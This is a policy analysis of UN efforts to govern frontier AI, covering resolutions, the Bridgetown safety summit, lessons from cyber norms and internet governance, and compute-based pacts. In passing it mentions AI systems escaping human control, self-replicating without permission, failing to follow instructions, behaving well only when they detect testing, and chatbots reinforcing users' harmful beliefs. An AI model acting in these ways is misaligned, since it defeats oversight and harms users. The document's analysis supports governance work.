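In the General Assembly's main resolutions on civilian AI and in the Global Digital Compact, governments have not named loss of control over AI or its use to kill large numbers of people. UN experts and the Secretary-General have named both dangers, and their language became much blunter in 2026.

Governments knew about these risks when they negotiated the texts. In November 2023, four months before the Assembly's first general resolution on AI, 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In the opening lines of the Pact for the Future, states wrote that they faced "rising catastrophic and existential risks". But the Compact, an annex to the Pact, mentions only "new risks for humanity" from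 emerging technologies in general.

### The wording compared

The table compares four texts written to be acceptable to governments with the words of UN experts and officials. The co-chairs wrote the Geneva summary themselves, but it records views that governments shared.

| Text | Loss of control | Mass-casualty misuse | Independent evaluation | Incident reporting | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
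| Resolution 78/265 (2024) | Not named | Only "malicious" design and use in general | Testing before release, with no requirement for outside testers | Channels for reporting "artificial intelligence incidents" | Only on use: "refrain from or cease" |
| Global Digital Compact (2024) | Only "robust human oversight" | Not named | Not named | Not named | None |
| Resolution 79/325 (2025) | Human oversight is a topic for discussion | Only "opportunities, risks and impacts" in general | Not named | Not named | None |
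| Geneva summary, four areas of convergence (2026) | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | None |
| Advisory Body's final report (2024) | "uncontrollable or uncontainable" systems | Malicious use by non-state actors | Common standards for "measuring and evaluating" AI | Voluntary sharing of "significant AI incidents" | "Red lines" might become necessary |
| Scientific Panel (2026) | Reliable methods of control "are lacking" | "catastrophic outcomes", including from misuse by novices | Institutions for it "remain embryonic" | Aviation and medicine as examples to adapt | None, because it may not recommend policy |
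| Guterres (2023–2026) | "runaway artificial intelligence" | "horrific levels of death and destruction" | "independent and credible oversight" | Openness about serious incidents and near misses | Models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety" |

The Assembly's first resolution is the most specific of the four texts in the first group. It encourages testing before release and ways for users and outsiders to report incidents. Yet in the preamble, states wrote that misuse could "hinder progress" towards the UN's development goals, which seems too mild a description for a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic.

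The Assembly then left incident reporting out of the seven topics it set for the Global Dialogue. When the Dialogue was launched in September 2025, UN News (2025) nevertheless listed the sharing of significant AI incidents among its purposes.

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the Dialogue's work on safety and were much more direct when they wrote for themselves. In September 2026, less than two weeks after the co-chairs' summary came out, they argued in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, 2026) that developers should release new systems only after independent testing against agreed thresholds, publish their safety protocols and report incidents. They also asked for a formal channel from the scientific panel to the Dialogue, because the scientists and the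 diplomats were working separately.

### What experts told the Advisory Body

In August 2024 the Advisory Body's secretariat asked 348 AI experts in 68 countries about risk. About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months. The Advisory Body singled out six worries:

| Risk | Share of experts concerned or very concerned |
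|---|---|
| Damage to the reliability of information, for example through disinformation | 78% |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality, including the concentration of wealth and power | 74% |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Use by states in ways that harm individuals | 65% |

Loss of control is not on this list. The survey drew on a broader group than the usual American and British specialists, and a government could cite it as a reason to prioritize disinformation and inequality.

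The survey's 18-month horizon makes it a poor guide to catastrophic risk. An expert who thought AI might escape human control in 2030 could still have reported little concern about this for the period before early 2026. The survey also measured only how many experts were concerned, not how bad they thought each outcome would be. The sample was not random, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

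### Why governments write less

Governments rarely explain what they leave out of a text. Their speeches, votes and successive drafts suggest four reasons.

Most UN members want more AI. Before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked capacity-building first, and a text devoted to catastrophe could easily become an argument for withholding technology from them. They may also mean different things by risk. Research ICT Africa's *Reflections on AI governance from AI for Good Summit* (2025) notes that concepts of AI risk differ across continents. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, gave one reason in November 2026, when he said that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. Ordinary cyberattacks are a more pressing problem for a government without such a team than a hypothetical superintelligence is.

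Many governments also distrust limits proposed by countries that are already ahead in a technology. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons but bars other members from acquiring them, and India has refused to join for that reason. A cap on the size of new AI models could protect the lead of American and Chinese companies in the same way.

The United States and China are both cautious about UN rules on their own developers, and either could block a phrase in a text that needed consensus. But the public drafts do not show who wanted early warnings cut from the Compact or "capabilities" cut from the panel's mandate, so it would be wrong to blame either country for every cut. Both had accepted the word "catastrophic" in the Bletchley Declaration, which committed them to very little.

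The civilian mandate is probably the weakest explanation. It lets negotiators leave weapons to other committees, and the Assembly was franker about risk in its 2024 resolution on military AI. But states could still have used a civilian text to name the risks of a company losing control of a model or a private group using one to design a virus, since neither is a military operation.

### From red lines to a call for control

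Maria Ressa, the journalist who now co-chairs the scientific panel, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 public figures had signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and ten Nobel laureates. They warned of engineered pandemics and wrote that meaningful human control would become increasingly difficult in the coming years. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on robustly enforced red lines, which would prohibit certain AI uses and behaviors. Their examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission. With less than a month left before that deadline, governments have not begun negotiating such an agreement.

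In its July 2026 report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the gap between capabilities and ways of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. It also noted that leading developers had begun to restrict the release of models that exceeded certain risk thresholds. The companies define these limits themselves.

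Two of the red lines signatories now chair the panel, so governments may wonder whether its warnings reflect the chairs' earlier views. However, the report needed broad consensus among 40 experts, and its findings on control are less specific than the red lines the chairs had supported.

In September 2026 several heads of AI companies called for slower development. AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Guterres warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety" in response to a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Guterres wanted the countries with the most advanced AI to exchange information and agree on common guardrails, but he did not ask for a slowdown. He thought a serious international summit would make sense "at the right moment".

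The most detailed proposal from governments came five days later. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for qualified independent evaluators.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
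3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The first request is for companies to adopt "mandatory" tests, but it does not specify who would compel them to do so. The third goes further than anything the Assembly has adopted, although the signatories promise only to explore it.

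The leaders of Norway and Finland launched the call with 18 other countries and the European Commission. Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were among them, so support for oversight of frontier AI extends beyond the West. The signatories promised to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) notes that the United States and China were missing. By late November, 32 states had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

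### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Xinhua reports that more than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome and left out military AI. The United States was due to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts.

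Guterres asked member states to develop "within the next year" a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for managing AI risk, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), which carried an AFP report. Speaking to reporters at the close, he asked them to "begin discussions" on it, which is a much easier request to meet. allAfrica lists six parts of his proposal:

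- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic requirements for transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can put these into practice

According to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), the UN Secretary-General wanted countries to use comparable evaluations and common terms and to learn from serious incidents, but he did not want them all to adopt the same approach.

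Gill described the framework even more modestly before the summit, as something countries could use to build their own safety systems. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said. A non-binding framework is easier to accept, but it leaves the independent oversight without an obvious source of authority. An evaluator with no legal powers can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees or a national government requires it. Guterres still has not proposed who would appoint the evaluators.

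The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua, it mainly calls for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They asked for stronger institutions to respond to AI risks and for shared computing power.

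The next day Guterres took the framework to the Security Council. According to Xinhua, he repeated his July request for common baselines and evaluation methods, and asked for whatever safeguards the risks require. He added that the companies that build the systems must be accountable and that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility. He named the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel as the means of building cooperation, and did not ask the Council for a decision.

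### Who has responded

Finland was pleased with the summit, which its minister Lulu Ranne said had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*.

French President Emmanuel Macron promoted his own initiative, the Paris Call, which he said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access. That would give developers a commercial reason to comply, which Guterres's proposal lacks. But the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in November 2026, so a company could accept it without changing much.

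Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety". He also said that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South. The statements are compatible if companies spread tested products while taking more care with new ones, but neither indicates what Microsoft would delay.

The American government has preferred a voluntary approach. In September President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a hoax" and hosted technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on safety. AFP, reporting from the summit, called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

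Guterres's deadline falls in November 2027, almost eleven months after he leaves office. The second Global Dialogue in May and the review of the Compact in September are the obvious occasions for governments to work on a framework, but neither has a mandate to produce one. Guterres said he would advise his successor that controlling AI properly was necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world".

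### Catastrophe and present harms

Some critics object that attention to catastrophe draws effort away from helping people AI already harms. Diplomats have limited time, and a company may prefer discussing a hypothetical superintelligence to discussing a lawsuit about its chatbot. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, want AI safety to cover AI's "social, political, and economic impact". They point to mass surveillance, discrimination, disinformation and data centres that use scarce water.

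Many of the same measures address both catastrophic risks and harms to individual users. Independent testers could check whether a model helps someone make a pathogen and whether it encourages a suicidal teenager to self-harm. Incident reports could cover both kinds of harm. The scientific panel's July report covers both and describes deaths linked to chatbots that reinforced users' beliefs.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published survey experiments in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Reading about existential risk from AI made participants more worried about it, but they remained more concerned about immediate harms. The experiments did not include diplomats, who have to choose what goes on an agenda.

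Some human rights campaigners do not see the two concerns as competing. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* publicised a demand to halt frontier AI, a stricter measure than any Guterres has proposed.

The objection is stronger when the remedies differ. A right of appeal for someone whom an algorithm wrongly accused of fraud would not stop a model from escaping its developer's control, and a threshold for dangerous capabilities would not help that person. The Dialogue has two days a year for both subjects and much else. But governments have so far spent little negotiating time on catastrophic risk, so a paragraph on testing frontier models would be unlikely to displace much work on present harms.

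## What UN work on cyber norms and the internet suggests

UN member states took more than 16 years to agree on norms for their conduct in cyberspace, and some have broken those norms since. A separate UN forum on the internet has lasted two decades without deciding anything. These cases suggest that the AI talks can continue for a long time, but give little reason to expect them to restrain anyone soon.

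### From a Russian proposal to a permanent body

Russia put the security of information technology on the General Assembly's agenda with a resolution in December 1998. The Assembly then left most of the work to small groups of government-nominated experts. Meyer (2026) explains in *Global Cyber Security* that each group met behind closed doors for about two years and issued a report only if all its members agreed.

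The first group failed in 2004 because of American opposition, according to WiredGov's *UN Norms*. Groups in 2010 and 2013 made more progress, and in 2015 a group of 20 experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. Under three of them, states should not damage infrastructure that the public depends on, attack another country's computer emergency teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for cyberattacks. Most of the rest call for action, such as answering a request for help. The Assembly endorsed the list by consensus.

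The next group failed to agree on a report in June 2017. The United States wanted the report to explain how the right of self-defence and the laws of war apply to cyberattacks. Cuba's expert objected that this would legitimise military action in cyberspace. Governments had found it easier to agree on voluntary restraint than on when they could lawfully retaliate.

In December 2018 the Assembly set up two rival processes. It voted 119 to 46 for Russia's proposal for a working group open to all states, and 138 to 12 for an American proposal for another expert group. At least 64 states must have voted for both. Both groups reached consensus in 2021 and upheld the 2015 norms, so the split took up diplomats' time but did not produce two sets of rules.

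A second open working group met from 2021 to 2025 and agreed on a single permanent body, the Global Mechanism. Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026) reports that the new body first met on 30 March 2026 and elected as chair Egriselda López, who was also preparing the first Global Dialogue on AI. That session ended without agreement on an agenda. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements at the first full plenary in July. Global Partners Digital (2026) warns that the Global Mechanism could stall if states treat consensus as unanimity.

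States took about 16.5 years to get from the first resolution to the norms, and just over 27 years to open a permanent body. If they moved at the same pace on AI, starting from the Assembly's first general resolution on it in March 2024, they would agree on norms in late 2040 and open a permanent forum in 2051. They have been much faster with AI institutions. The Global Dialogue met 28 months after that resolution, although only one more session is arranged. States have not started to draft norms for frontier developers.

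### Whether states keep the norms

In December 2015, months after the experts agreed on the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia and Ukraine were already in conflict, so this was a hard test for norms meant mainly for peacetime, but a Russian expert had just helped write them.

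Meyer concludes that states have often ignored the norms, for example by planting malware in one another's power grids, transport controls and water systems. Devanny (2025), in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*, is harsher. He argues that a government that breaks a norm risks little beyond embarrassment, and that the planting of malware in infrastructure appears to have worsened since 2015. He also points out that the diplomats who negotiate norms do not control the military and intelligence agencies that carry out attacks. AI has a similar problem, because a foreign ministry may promise restraint while an economics ministry tries to help the country's companies win.

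Some officials are more positive. In The Record's *Cyber norms serving their purpose despite ongoing attacks, says U.S. official*, an American diplomat defended the norms about three years after all UN members had agreed to them in 2021. This view is reasonable if the norms are meant to give governments an agreed standard to cite when they accuse one another. It is also hard to disprove, because researchers can't count the attacks that governments considered and rejected. The norms have failed to prevent serious violations, but that doesn't prove they have had no effect.

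There is also little evidence on what governments do at home. Pawlak (2026) found in *A UN Effect?* that only a few countries, among them Australia, Canada and Russia, had publicly linked their own policies to particular norms. Czechia is the only UN member to have published its answers to a UN survey on the subject. In 2025 states could not make substantial progress even on a voluntary checklist.

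Pawlak identified 55 activities within the European Union that put the norms into practice. He counted any measure that matched a norm's aims, whether or not the EU had adopted it for that reason, so the total is better evidence that EU policy fits the norms than that the UN caused it. He also found that the EU has put positive duties into practice more readily than prohibitions, and has done best where laws come with enforcement. If the same is true of AI, governments would find it easier to keep a promise to make developers test models and report incidents than a promise to stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

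The cyber talks have had some practical results. Since May 2024 governments have had a directory of diplomats and technical experts in other countries whom they can contact after an incident. A similar directory for AI would cost little and would not require governments to agree on what counts as a violation. Devanny considers help for countries with weak defences to be the greatest tangible achievement of cyber diplomacy, but notes that Britain and the United States are cutting their assistance.

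### Twenty years of the Internet Governance Forum

The Internet Governance Forum came out of a dispute over who should control the internet's system of names and addresses. The United States supervised the system through a contract with ICANN, a private non-profit organisation. Before a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, many governments wanted to end this special role, but the United States refused. As a compromise, governments left the system alone and asked the Secretary-General to convene a forum where they could discuss internet policy with companies, engineers and civil society. They gave the forum no power to supervise anyone or make binding decisions.

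The United States gave up its role in 2016, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance increased pressure on it. ICANN's own community worked out the new arrangement. Many of the people involved also attended the Forum, which probably helped them understand one another's positions, but the decision was made elsewhere.

The Forum's clearest effect has been the spread of forums modeled on it. In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), states welcomed more than 170 national, regional and youth forums, which cover a majority of UN members. They also praised the Forum for more substantive results, but named no law or company policy that had changed because of it.

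Companies and engineers had good reason to keep attending the Forum, since attendance committed them to nothing and a successful open forum weakened the case for an organisation run by governments alone. The United States and its allies supported it for much the same reason. In 2009, however, China opposed renewing the Forum without reform because the first few yearly meetings had left American control in place. It continued to take part but started its own World Internet Conference in 2014. China has taken a similar approach to AI, supporting the Global Dialogue while setting up an organisation in Shanghai.

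In the 2025 document, states acknowledged that weak institutions and a lack of money and technology keep many developing countries out of digital policy talks. They asked the Forum to attract more governments from these countries.

The review of December 2025 made three main changes:

- The Forum became a permanent UN body. Until then, the Assembly had renewed it for five or ten years at a time.
- States promised its secretariat stable staffing and resources under the UN's budget procedures, and asked the Secretary-General to propose a source of lasting funding. It had previously depended on donations.
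- They asked the Forum to set up a dialogue among governments, with other participants present.

Supporters of different internet governance models all approved of parts of the text. *UN General Assembly marks the end of the Internet Governance Year 2025*, from Germany's domain registry DENIC, welcomed the recognition of companies, engineers and civil society. The RCC, the post-Soviet communications group, wrote that the text supports a "multilateral approach", which usually means one led by states. DENIC's reading is better because the text states that internet governance must remain "multi-stakeholder in nature".

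The Forum's history is encouraging for the Global Dialogue because it shows that a body without powers can last long enough to become permanent. But the Forum survived partly because it threatened nobody, so its survival is poor evidence of influence.

### How far the comparisons hold

| | State conduct in cyberspace | Internet governance | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the technology | Governments direct their own operations, mostly over private networks | Thousands of companies and other organisations run the networks | A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese |
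| How visible violations are | Malware can stay hidden, and governments dispute who planted it | Internet shutdowns are obvious, but the Forum has no rules to enforce | Outsiders can see a release or a large data centre, but not what happens in training |
| How fast the technology changes | Methods change quickly, but power grids and hospitals remain the targets | The basic protocols change over decades | The length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles within months |
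| Who leads | Experts from governments at first, and all states since 2021 | Governments, companies, engineers and civil society together | Independent scientists assess the evidence, and governments and others discuss it |

The comparison with cyber norms is weakest on the question of control. A government can keep a promise not to attack power grids by giving orders to its own agencies, but to keep a promise about frontier AI, it has to regulate a company that may be one of the country's most valuable. However, a regulator can demand documents from a company and fine it for lying, which no foreign government can do to a spy agency. If the United States and China wanted to enforce an AI norm, they would therefore have better tools than they have against each other's hackers.

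Some AI rules could also be easier to verify than cyber norms. A few people with laptops can prepare a cyberattack, while training a frontier model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips, but they would find it much harder to establish whether a developer had hidden a bad test result, or whether a model had behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested.

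The cyber norms have lasted because they are general. A norm against damaging a hospital's computers applies whatever software the attacker uses. Some AI norms, such as a duty to report serious incidents, could be equally durable. But a rule based on computing power or a test score could be out of date before 193 states had finished negotiating it.

Cyber norms and AI also differ in who drafts the rules. A small group that included the leading cyber powers wrote the 2015 norms, and the whole Assembly then endorsed them. AI has no equivalent group at the UN. The scientific panel may not recommend policy, and participants in the Dialogue do not negotiate. Companies have more access to the Dialogue than to the cyber talks, where one government can object to a company or campaign group taking part without giving reasons. Canada and Chile proposed making objections public and settling them by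 vote if necessary. Their paper had 42 co-sponsors, but other states resisted it.

The comparison with internet governance fails for a different reason: in 2005 the internet already had organisations that assigned addresses and wrote protocols, and network operators followed them because their networks had to connect. The Internet Governance Forum did not need to make decisions because other bodies were already making the necessary ones. Frontier AI developers, however, can sell their models whether or not their competitors' models are safe, and no established international body decides when a model is safe enough to release. If the Global Dialogue on AI Governance only hosts discussions, the companies and whichever governments choose to regulate them will continue to make that decision.

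### The cybercrime treaty and the vote on AI

The UN once turned a divisive Russian proposal on technology into a treaty. On 27 December 2019, the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on a cybercrime convention. The American delegate said there was "no consensus" on the need for a treaty, and she and the EU's representative argued that an existing UN group was already studying the question, according to Associated Press' *UN gives green light to draft treaty to combat cybercrime* (2019).

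The opponents joined the negotiations anyway. In May 2021 the Assembly unanimously adopted the terms for the talks, after three amendments on transparency and inclusion, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Outlining Terms for Negotiating Cybercrime Treaty* records. Western governments then secured human rights safeguards, which Iran tried and failed to remove in the final session. The Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024, five years after the first divided vote.

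According to the United Nations, 71 states and the European Union signed the Convention against Cybercrime in Hanoi in October 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists Australia, Austria and Belgium among the signatories. All three had voted against starting the talks, as the UN General Assembly's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2019) shows. The United States did not sign in Hanoi. Việt Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime* reports that the treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect and that Vietnam's, in April 2026, was the third.

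Russia's AI draft also received 79 votes in favour when the Second Committee approved it in November 2026. The equal totals are a coincidence, but Western states again objected that there was no consensus and that the UN already had a process for the subject. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland opposed both texts, and Zambia abstained both times. Mexico abstained in 2019 but voted for the AI draft.

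The 2019 resolution created a committee to write a treaty, while the AI draft mainly supports existing bodies. Russia says the draft creates no duplicate process, EconoTimes reports. A closer parallel is an earlier Russian resolution on cybercrime, from December 2018, which only asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. Russia proposed the treaty a year later.

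Russia could try to start treaty talks on AI by winning a UN vote, as it did with cybercrime, but agreement would be harder. Nearly every government wants help catching online fraudsters, which the cybercrime convention provides through the exchange of electronic evidence. A treaty on frontier AI would restrict companies that the United States and China want to protect. Western states also joined the cybercrime talks because a treaty written without them could have legitimised broad surveillance powers. They would have a similar reason to join talks on AI, but a treaty without the United States would leave out most frontier developers.

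## What universal membership gains and costs in governing frontier AI

An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the computing power that frontier AI needs. One among all 193 UN members would apply in more places but would probably place weaker obligations on each country. Which states write the rules is a separate question from which states must follow them, since even people who want a small group to write the rules rarely think the rules should apply only to that group.

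### The case for a few capable states

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the most demanding version of the case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitors those above 10²². Inspectors would watch how developers use their chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building.

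An executive council would run the agreement, and at first only the two leading governments would sit on it. The council can respond faster to new technology when fewer governments have to approve a change. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions if necessary.

The United States and China would need other states to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years. The limit of 16 chips would also apply to universities and small companies everywhere, and neither Washington nor Beijing can lawfully inspect those in other countries without their governments' consent. Scher and colleagues admit that the political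 will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes a milder version of this argument. It argues that small groups of frontier states, or of like-minded states with the right expertise, may have to deal with urgent risks first, and that broad membership matters more for lasting agreement.

Trade talks show how much slower a large group can be. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) compare two rounds in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38 per cent. The later talks also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of parties was not the only reason they took 11 times as long. Cihon and colleagues also note that talks on a new technology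 are hardest when a few states have far more at stake than the rest, or when companies know far more than governments; both conditions hold for frontier AI.

### The case for including every state

Camelli and de Mooij concede that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards, but they argue that the UN has more legitimacy. Rules made by a smaller group would reflect the power of its members, they say, and only the UN can bring sovereignty, fairness and safety into one negotiation. Legitimacy matters most when a rule requires a sacrifice. A government that has to turn away a profitable data centre or admit foreign inspectors will find that hard to defend at home if its competitors wrote the rule.

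*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) adds a practical argument. Few states can build the most advanced systems, but many can run or copy them. Someone could use AI to design a pathogen in one country and release it in another. A developer who wants to avoid the rules could also operate from any country outside the agreement.

Separate clubs can work against each other. From 1987, governments trying to save the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Cihon and colleagues point out that governments took nearly three decades to fix the resulting conflict with climate policy. Something similar could happen with AI if a development fund gave out computing power that a safety pact was trying to limit. Small delegations also cannot afford to attend meetings of half a dozen bodies.

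### What a pact of two would cover

According to figures from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States accounts for 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for 15 per cent. An agreement between these two countries alone would therefore cover about 90 per cent of that computing power.

These figures are uncertain. They match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which studied a dataset of 500 machines. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the data, estimates that the dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity in March 2025. It considered the distribution broadly representative, but has since retired the dataset and warned that countries' shares may change dramatically. If the dataset covered 15 per cent of capacity and the two countries held only 70 per cent of the rest, their pact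 would cover 73 per cent of the total.

For training, however, 90 per cent may be too low. On a public data dashboard, Poleg sorts the computing power behind frontier models by country, and by August 2026 nearly all of it was American or Chinese. The 75 per cent also counts only machines in the United States, so a pact that bound American companies wherever they operate would also cover their data centres in the Gulf.

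Whatever the pact covers at first, its grip will weaken as developers learn to get the same capability from less computing power. Suppose the amount needed falls sixfold a year. Take a state with one thirtieth of America's computing power, which is 2.5 per cent of the total. The time it needs to reach today's leading capability is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement:

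ln 30 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.9 years

The 10 per cent outside the pact is enough for four states of that size. A state with a tenth as much as one of these would need just 15 months longer.

The calculation assumes that the smaller state has the necessary skills and data, learns of every improvement, keeps a constant stock of chips, and devotes the same share of them to its largest training run as the leader does. The table shows what happens when an assumption changes.

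| Change | Time to reach today's leading capability |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 years |
| The cost of computing for a given capability falls tenfold every two years, as in the older estimates that Ho and colleagues cite | 3 years |
| The computing power needed falls only twofold a year, because the pact also restricts research | 4.9 years |
| The smaller state's own computing power doubles every nine months, the growth rate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 1.3 years |
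| Five American companies split their country's computing power equally, while the smaller state puts all of its own into one project | 1 year |
| Someone steals or publishes the leading model | Almost none |

Scher and colleagues want to limit research as well as chips because the rate is slower when research is restricted. The leading companies probably make many of the efficiency gains that outsiders later use, so stopping their research would slow everyone. The last row is the most awkward case for a pact based on chips, because if Chinese companies could keep publishing their best models, every other country would have them at once.

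Catching up matters most if the pact stops the leaders from advancing, because other countries can then reach their level. If the leaders continue under safety rules, the smaller state stays about two years behind. It would also have only one thirtieth of America's capacity to run the model. That would limit the model's economic and military use, but it would not stop a small group that needs only one copy to help design a virus. Two governments could therefore start the pact alone, but on most of these assumptions they would need other countries' cooperation within one to five years.

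### How far the gains hold up

States can comply with rules without considering them legitimate. Ho and colleagues note that many states outside the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, follow its standards because they consider it in their own interest. Legitimacy matters more where markets don't reward compliance, as with inspections, but it has less effect on the states that matter most here. If 191 governments considered a rule fair but the United States and China ignored it, frontier development would continue much as before.

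The argument about data centres and chips is stronger. A few countries control critical parts of the chip supply chain, and by 2023 Japan and the Netherlands had joined the United States in restricting sales to China. A pact without such suppliers would be hard to enforce. But a group of perhaps 20 states could include nearly all of them, while Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's most advanced AI chips, is not a UN member. Tanner and colleagues report that Taiwan was able to endorse the principles of the American-led Pax Silica in a separate statement.

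A better reason for wide membership is that nobody can predict who will develop frontier AI. A country that looks irrelevant in 2026 could hold a few per cent of the world's computing power by 2029. That country would be easier to hold to the rules if it had accepted them before it had an industry to protect.

A voice for people exposed to harm matters because two powers could make a deal at others' expense. They might promise not to use AI against each other's power grids without protecting anyone else's, or keep selling abroad what they restrict at home. The argument for including other governments is weak where it assumes they would ask for safety. Before the Geneva Dialogue they ranked capacity-building first, and some governments use AI against their own people. Still, more than 30 states have signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models, so a wider membership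 would bring in some governments that care about the risk.

Broad agreements survive changes of government better than narrow ones. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice, and the agreement still exists. The 1987 American-Soviet treaty on medium-range missiles ended when the United States withdrew in 2019. But a frontier AI agreement could survive a withdrawal and still achieve little. On the shares above, a universal agreement would still cover 85 per cent of computing power if China left, but only 25 per cent if the United States did.

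### What wide membership costs

The Paris Agreement also shows how a large membership can weaken a text. According to Cihon and colleagues, negotiators chose voluntary pledges with few legal duties so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. This weakened the agreement for every other country, and the United States later withdrew.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a paper on China's new AI organisation, describes this as a choice between two kinds of institution: a like-minded group that writes rules for its members, and a wide coalition that accepts thin rules in return for breadth. The paper includes scores for existing initiatives:

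| Initiative | Breadth of membership (0–1) | Emphasis on development (0–2) | Formality (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |
| Bletchley safety summit | 0.60 | 0 | 2 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| China's proposed organisation | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |

The scores fit the complaint that a universal forum drifts towards development issues. They fit the complaint that such a forum produces weak rules less well, because the Bletchley summit had a narrower membership than the UN bodies and was less formal. The EU's rules are strong because it can make law, and a group of governments without that power can produce a text as vague as any at the UN. The scores are one paper's judgements on a handful of cases, so they are only suggestive.

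Bloc politics is a drawback of universal membership. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the American resolution of 2024 first drew sponsors mostly from developed countries and the Chinese one from developing countries, but it also finds that universal membership does not seem to have limited states' participation in AI initiatives. Camelli and de Mooij worry that a dispute over technological sovereignty would harden the blocs, and the vote on Russia's draft in November 2026 suggests they were right. A two-member pact would not avoid this problem, since its only members would be the main rivals.

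Secrecy is a harder problem because with AI, unlike with nuclear weapons, a description of how a developer achieved something may be enough to help a competitor do the same. Anthropic agreed to give METR access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but still removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

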